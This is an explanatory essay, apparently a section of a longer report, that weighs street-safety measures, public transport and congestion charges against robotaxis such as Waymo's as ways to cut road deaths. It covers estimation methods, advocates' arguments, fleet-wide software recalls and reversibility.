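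Empty miles can inflate estimates of crashes prevented, even when the data are good. Waymo estimated in 2026 that, at more than 4 million miles a week, its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The estimate compares them with human drivers covering the same distance, including the miles the cars drove empty. If people would otherwise have driven only the miles with passengers, the cars prevented roughly half as many crashes.

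Changes in how officials classify roads and injuries can hide a real improvement or create a false one. OSR's *20mph speed limit*, from the British statistics regulator, explains that after the speed limit changed in Wales, collisions were bound to rise on 20 mph roads and fall on 30 mph roads because far more roads were now 20 mph. Looking at only one of these groups is therefore misleading. The regulator also recommends using at least three years of data from before the change and three from after.

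The choice of comparison can matter more than any of these. *Assessing the unintended health impacts of road transport policies and interventions* cites an estimate that London's congestion charge prevented 40 to 70 crashes a year in the zone. Green and colleagues compared London with other British cities and estimated 40 a month, or about 480 a year. The charge would look like a minor safety measure on the lower estimate, but on the higher one it is among the most effective charging schemes in the evidence.

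A simpler method is to multiply the miles removed by the average casualty rate. *A Stated Preference Study to Explore Market-Based Instruments to Reduce Car Usage* applies this to a Belfast scheme that would remove about 38 million car miles a year. At 5 deaths, 85 serious injuries and 322 slight injuries per billion miles, it estimates about 3 fewer serious injuries and 12 fewer slight ones a year, with no real change in deaths. The method assumes that casualties fall in proportion to miles driven (an elasticity of 1), which fits the pooled evidence for injuries but is somewhat too high for deaths.

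Counting only serious injuries can make slower traffic look worse than it is. Some people who would have died in a faster crash survive with severe injuries, and *The impact of urban speed reduction programmes on health system cost* finds that a speed programme may raise injury costs for this reason. A study that measured only hospital spending would then count these survivors only as an added cost.

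## Whether fewer vehicles reduce risk more reliably than better vehicles

In the worked example, the ranking of robotaxis depends on how much of the city's driving they take over, which a city can't know in advance. Some people therefore prefer street measures, public transport and less driving, which they think reduce deaths and injuries more reliably, even where robotaxis are forecast to prevent more of them.

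### The argument, step by step

1. A trip that nobody drives cannot end in a crash.
2. Researchers have already measured what street measures and public transport save.
3. These savings do not depend on any company's software.
4. Street measures and public transport do not add driving, and self-driving cars probably do.
5. Fewer vehicles are therefore a surer way to cut road deaths than better vehicles.

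Eliminating a car trip eliminates the risk of a crash on that trip, but deaths do not always fall in proportion to driving. The remaining drivers may speed up, as they did on some American roads in 2020, and people who give up a car trip may walk instead, which is riskier per mile for them.

Researchers have measured the effects of calmer streets well, especially in London. Estimates for public transport rely more on calculation, and the best direct evidence comes from German strikes, which show what happens when a whole system stops. Waymo's effect on injuries has now been measured too, over 271.3 million driverless miles, so the evidence for fewer vehicles and the evidence for better vehicles differ less in strength than they did a few years ago.

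Planters and trains depend on councils, courts and voters leaving them in place, but not on a software company keeping its promises.

When a new train line takes cars off a congested road, other drivers may fill the space unless the city charges drivers to use it or gives it to buses. Self-driving cars probably add driving, but if they cut deaths per mile by two-thirds, the miles they take over from human drivers would have to triple before the benefit disappeared.

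Many of the measures that people defend with this argument also do not reduce the number of vehicles. Zipper lists speed-limiting devices, limits on the size of SUVs and pickups, protected bike lanes, wider pavements, roundabouts, narrower lanes, traffic cameras, and more buses and trains. Only the buses and trains are mainly meant to reduce car trips. Speed-limiting devices and smaller SUVs are better vehicles, even though humans drive them. Cities or governments could start on all the listed measures now and already know roughly what they do. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it supports choosing tested measures over untested ones rather than fewer vehicles over better ones.

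A more certain reduction in deaths can also be a smaller one. A city that is sure to prevent two deaths prevents fewer than a city with an even chance of preventing ten or none, which prevents five on average.

### Who argues for fewer vehicles

Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argues that even if self-driving cars cut deaths after allowing for extra driving, that would not justify giving them priority, because other measures cost much less and work sooner. This is a strong argument about how to spend public money, but it is weaker against robotaxis, since investors and riders pay for them and a city that allows them can still build speed humps. Zipper accepts that cities can and should pursue many measures at once.

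Street-safety advocates are more hostile to robotaxis. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), written for the climate group San Diego 350, compares them to a medicine that hides the symptoms of car dependency and has side effects of its own. Hatlestad points instead to Helsinki and to Hoboken, New Jersey, which has had no traffic death since 2017. Hoboken has about 60,000 people, so at the national rate it would have about six road deaths a year, and luck cannot explain so many years without one. But its residents live in little more than a square mile across the river from Manhattan, and another American city could copy its crossings and speed limits more easily than its density.

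Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to promoters who present self-driving cars as the only answer to road deaths, though they do not dispute that the cars could be safe. They prefer the Safe System approach, which began in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia in the 1990s. Under this approach, road designers are responsible for making people's inevitable mistakes survivable. Bailey and Erickson cite an analysis of 53 countries from 1994 to 2015, in which those that had adopted the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines. These countries may also differ in other ways, such as policing or car use, so the comparison cannot isolate the approach's effect.

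They also wrote that vehicle technology, road design, regulation and policy could bring deaths close to zero without AI. The United States had 36,355 road deaths in 2019 and 36,640 in 2025. Most of these measures were available throughout that period, which suggests that the country was slow to adopt them rather than that they failed.

### Who argues for better vehicles

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* in December 2025 that "there is a public health imperative" to expand robotaxis quickly. He compared Waymo's record to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the benefit is too large to withhold. The comparison works for injuries per mile but less well for a whole city, because some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, where their risk was already low.

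The state safety offices support part of this case. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argues that the standard for self-driving cars should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. He wants officials to judge the cars on data from millions of miles rather than one viral video. GHSA also asks for the means to monitor the cars, and it does not put self-driving cars ahead of street measures.

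Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people who lost relatives in crashes, falls between the two camps. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, describes the group's proposal that a self-driving car should be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average across the conditions it is approved for, and never less safe than them in any one set of conditions. The second requirement is meant to stop a company from offsetting a bad record on motorways with an excellent one on quiet streets.

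Waymo's cars could pass or fail a test of being ten times as safe as average, depending on which crashes regulators counted. They have 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe, and 95% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury, which makes them about 20 times as safe. For fatal crashes alone, the best estimate is only about three times as safe. Ten times as safe is the strictest threshold that Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled, and they found that waiting for it led to more deaths in the long run.

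In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that driving should be illegal once self-driving cars endanger other people less than human drivers do. People may have a right to risk their own lives, they argue, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented. They cite drink-driving laws as evidence that the public resents risks that motor travel does not require. Once self-driving cars are safer for others, anyone who takes the wheel adds such a risk and becomes the moral equivalent of a "drunk robot". Until then, they argue, it is unethical to sell self-driving cars at all.

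They describe two ways the law might get there. Someone hurt by a human driver could sue for negligence, arguing that the driver chose not to use the car's safer self-driving system. Victims or a government could also sue manufacturers for selling cars that people can still drive, arguing that the resulting injuries were foreseeable.

The comparison with drunk driving is plausible by Waymo's figures. Human drivers have about 5.6 times the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars, and Compton and Berning of NHTSA estimated in 2015 that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. But the argument applies only to people who could use a self-driving car instead, and nobody can buy one yet.

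The principle that people may not impose avoidable risks on others supports more than self-driving cars. It would also require a city to justify keeping a 30 mph limit on a residential street, and a passenger to justify taking a robotaxi where there is a train. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that the law tolerates risks that a lower speed limit would remove. They suggest that the public has never demanded speed limiters because drivers see them as a restriction, but that drivers will see a self-driving car as an improvement. If so, better vehicles may win more public support than slower streets.

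### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean at least four things, and an option can do well on one and badly on another:

- the measured effect varies little from place to place
- the saving does not depend much on public consent
- the measure is unlikely to fail suddenly
- the measure is hard to reverse for bad reasons and easy to reverse for good ones

Waymo's measured effect is at least as consistent as that of most street measures, but physical changes to streets are much less likely to fail all at once.

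### How much the measured effects vary

| Measure | Weakest result | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, injuries inside the area | Below the 35% average, in recent outer London schemes | 69% fewer, Waltham Forest |
| Humps and similar, injuries | 25% fewer, Elvik's residential figure | 42% fewer, London zones |
| 20 mph signs, casualties | Little effect, Belfast | 20% fewer than on similar English roads, Wales |
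| Congestion charges, crashes | 8% fewer, New York | 25% to 35% fewer, London |
| Waymo, injury crashes per mile | 65% fewer, Los Angeles | 90% fewer, San Francisco |
| Cruise, crashes per mile | More than human drivers, San Francisco | No other result |

The percentages measure different things, so only the range from each measure's weakest to strongest result can be compared. Waymo's range is narrow, and most of it may come from the choice of benchmark, since the IIHS reductions for the same three cities run only from 75% to 81%. Results for signs and charges vary much more because their effects depend on how fast traffic was moving before and how drivers respond.

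The effect of self-driving cars varies between companies, and by more than the effect of any street measure varies. In the same city, Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, while Waymo's crashed much less often. A street scheme that disappoints usually does little, whereas a bad self-driving system can make roads more dangerous. There is no precise estimate of either approach's effect on deaths alone.

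Waymo's results are consistent because its cars run versions of the same software everywhere. Neighbourhood schemes in Lambeth and Waltham Forest have different designers, streets and budgets, so their results differ, but a mistake in one does not spread to the other.

### Who has to consent

Measures that restrict driving inconvenience some voters and can be reversed. London boroughs removed 27 of their 113 low-traffic neighbourhoods, and injuries there went back up. In Wales, the lower speed limit survived a vote in parliament, but Wrexham returned some of its roads to 30 mph. In Italy, a regional court annulled Bologna's city-wide 30 km/h scheme in January 2026.

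Congestion charges have been even harder to introduce and keep. Voters rejected proposed charges by about three to one in Edinburgh in 2005 and about four to one in Greater Manchester in 2008. London extended its charging zone westwards in 2007, and a new mayor, Boris Johnson, abolished the extension less than four years later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted the city's charge in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and later revived it at $9 instead of $15. Soon after it began, the federal government tried to withdraw its approval, and the MTA went to court to keep the charge running.

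A congestion charge can also win public support once people have tried it. Stockholm ran a seven-month trial in 2006, and voters then narrowly approved the charge in a referendum. It has been in place since 2007.

Public consent for reducing traffic is probably hardest to win in car-dependent suburbs, where doing so also tends to prevent the fewest deaths and injuries. Traffic filters have done less in outer London, and a suburban bus carrying five people may add about as much risk as it removes. Residents with no good alternative to driving mostly pay a road charge rather than drive less. The case for fewer vehicles is therefore strongest in dense cities and much weaker in the places where many Americans live.

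Robotaxis require little sacrifice from residents, but they need permission from regulators. Hatlestad reports that San Diego's transit board voted to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who was once enthusiastic about Waymo, has told the state that a company should "prove it before you deploy it". One state agency can restrict a whole fleet, as California did when it barred Waymo from its motorways in November 2026. In London, by contrast, each borough made its own decision about its planters.

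### Failures that strike a whole fleet

A human driver who misreads a sign puts one car in the wrong place, but self-driving software may make the same mistake in every car that meets that sign. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which a self-driving car crashes or gives up control would be routine for a human. That makes these failures hard to foresee, because nobody would think to test a human driver on those situations.

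In an October 2023 crash, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while running the same software as every other Cruise car. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. It paid the victim roughly $10 million, according to Zipper, and never regained its position.

San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness, the cars' reliance on remote workers. The cut affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that replies came late and cars stood still in the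 road.

In an invented example, a fleet of 800 cars normally makes 80 requests for help an hour, and each takes a worker one minute, so one or two workers can keep up. If every car then meets six dark traffic signals an hour and asks for help at one in five, requests rise to 960 an hour and the company needs 16 workers. Any shared support service that is large enough for a normal day can be too small for an emergency.

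A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the road might mean moving them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the larger worry that hundreds of cars could freeze in the road after an earthquake or during a fire. Crash statistics would miss most of that harm because a car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

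### The recalls and the motorway ban

A recall of a self-driving fleet usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may go. Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), give the dates of the recalls over flooded roads and construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) cover the later recalls.

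| Failure | Cars recalled | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, December 2025 | More than 3,000 | Software update | Most violations came after the update; NHTSA began a new inquiry in November 2026 |
| Driving into flooded roads, spring 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on when and where cars drive, applied the same day | Waymo was still working on a final fix in May |
| Entering motorway construction zones, spring 2026 | 3,871 | Motorway limits, then an update to every car by 29 June | Cars entered closed lanes again by October |
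| Entering closed motorway lanes, autumn 2026 | 4,488 | Motorway driving stopped nationwide | No final fix by 30 November |
| Responding to police directing traffic, autumn 2026 | 4,488 | Update completed on 6 November | Waymo finished the update before it filed the recall |

Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones 13 times in April and May, and 12 of those entries happened on two days: five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Independent mistakes by human drivers would rarely cluster like this. In the May cases, the cars drove between the cones because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

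Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June, after it began installing the update. From 1 October to 6 November its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes, and on 9 November three cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (also described in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways from 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using motorways in its other cities.

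According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in any of the closed-lane incidents. The DMV was concerned about workers in those lanes, who have little protection from a car travelling at speed.

### The crash record and the speed of a fix

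Waymo's crash rate on city streets hardly changed during this series of failures. In the first half of 2026, which included the flood and the 13 construction incidents, its cars had about 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The failures embarrassed the company and blocked roads, but there was no recorded rise in injuries. However, Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where the most worrying failures happened.

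By a rough calculation, one software fault that caused three fatal crashes would cancel the reduction in fatal crashes that Waymo achieves in a year. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. Over that distance human drivers would be in about 4.4 fatal crashes, and Waymo's estimated rate gives 1.5. For all crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the reduction is about 40 a year, so a fault would have to cause about 40 such crashes to cancel it. If only the miles with passengers replace human driving, the yearly reductions fall to about one fatal crash and 21 crashes that kill or seriously injure someone.

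Software updates can also address safety problems faster than any measure available for human drivers. Waymo put its flood limits on every car the day one of them drove into the water. Its construction-zone update reached the whole fleet in two weeks, whereas a safety device fitted only to new cars takes more than a decade to reach most of the cars on the road. However, while limits on where the cars may go worked at once, the updates meant to teach them about school buses and construction zones appear to have fallen short.

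Koopman proposes that companies restart their safety records after each major update. This is workable for injuries at Waymo's present size, but no version of the software would ever have enough miles to prove anything about deaths.

Public transport can also fail suddenly. A strike can stop a whole transit system for a day, as the German strikes did, and a power cut that freezes robotaxis can also stop a metro. Street measures such as humps and planters avoid these failures because they work without electricity, staff or a network connection. A city that had replaced its buses with robotaxis would be more vulnerable, because one fault could strand passengers who no longer had another way to travel.

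### How easily each side can be reversed

Measures that are easy to reverse let a city correct its mistakes, but they also let opponents undo its successes. A council can remove planters in a day. Signs are almost as easy to change, and drivers in Wrexham sped up again within weeks. Humps and narrowed lanes cost money to remove, and cities don't dig up metro lines after an election. The cheapest ways to calm traffic are therefore the easiest to undo, so a city that wants its safety gains to last should follow the first signs and planters with rebuilt streets.

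A robotaxi fleet is easy to withdraw while it is small. California took Waymo off its motorways with just an order, and riders could still call an ordinary taxi. Withdrawal gets harder as people come to depend on self-driving cars. Households that had sold their cars would need to buy one again, and families who had moved further out because the commute had become restful would still live far from work. Sparrow and Howard expect people to lose the skill of driving as cars drive for them. If they are right, a country with a faulty fleet might be unable to return safely to human drivers.

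### Whether the promise of self-driving cars delays street measures

Zipper worries that officials who dislike controversial decisions, such as taking a lane from cars, will use self-driving cars as an excuse and say, "Let's just wait and see if technology makes the problem go away." Zipper names no city where this has happened. Bailey and Erickson go further and claim that talk of safety has already "largely silenced" discussion of other solutions. Their evidence is statements about self-driving cars by carmakers, consultants and officials. These show that the promise of safety was common, but not that any council dropped a scheme because of it. Bailey and Erickson also point out that engineers and policymakers were working on other safety measures all along.

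The clearest example is Nashville's $5.4 billion transit plan. Opponents argued that self-driving cars would soon make its light rail obsolete, and in May 2018 voters rejected the plan by nearly two to one. It is hard to know how much the argument mattered, because the plan also needed higher taxes and the mayor who proposed it had resigned two months earlier.

San Francisco, by contrast, became the first Californian city to install speed cameras in 2025, when Waymo's cars were already common there. One city is weak evidence of a wider pattern, but it shows that street measures are still possible after robotaxis arrive. A proper test would count the speed humps, traffic filters, cameras and lower speed limits that cities approved before and after robotaxis arrived, and compare the change with that in similar cities without robotaxis.

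Self-driving cars could also make it harder for cities to calm their streets. Zipper warns that exaggerated safety claims could help the industry persuade Congress to stop states and cities from regulating the cars. A city could then still build speed humps, but it might not be able to charge robotaxis for driving without passengers or ban them from streets it wants quiet.

In the worked example, lower speeds prevent 7.5 deaths a year in the middle case, so if officials waited five years to lower them, about 38 more people would die. A robotaxi fleet doing 10% of the driving would need eight years at full size to save as many lives, and it would save them whether or not the city had lowered speeds in the meantime.
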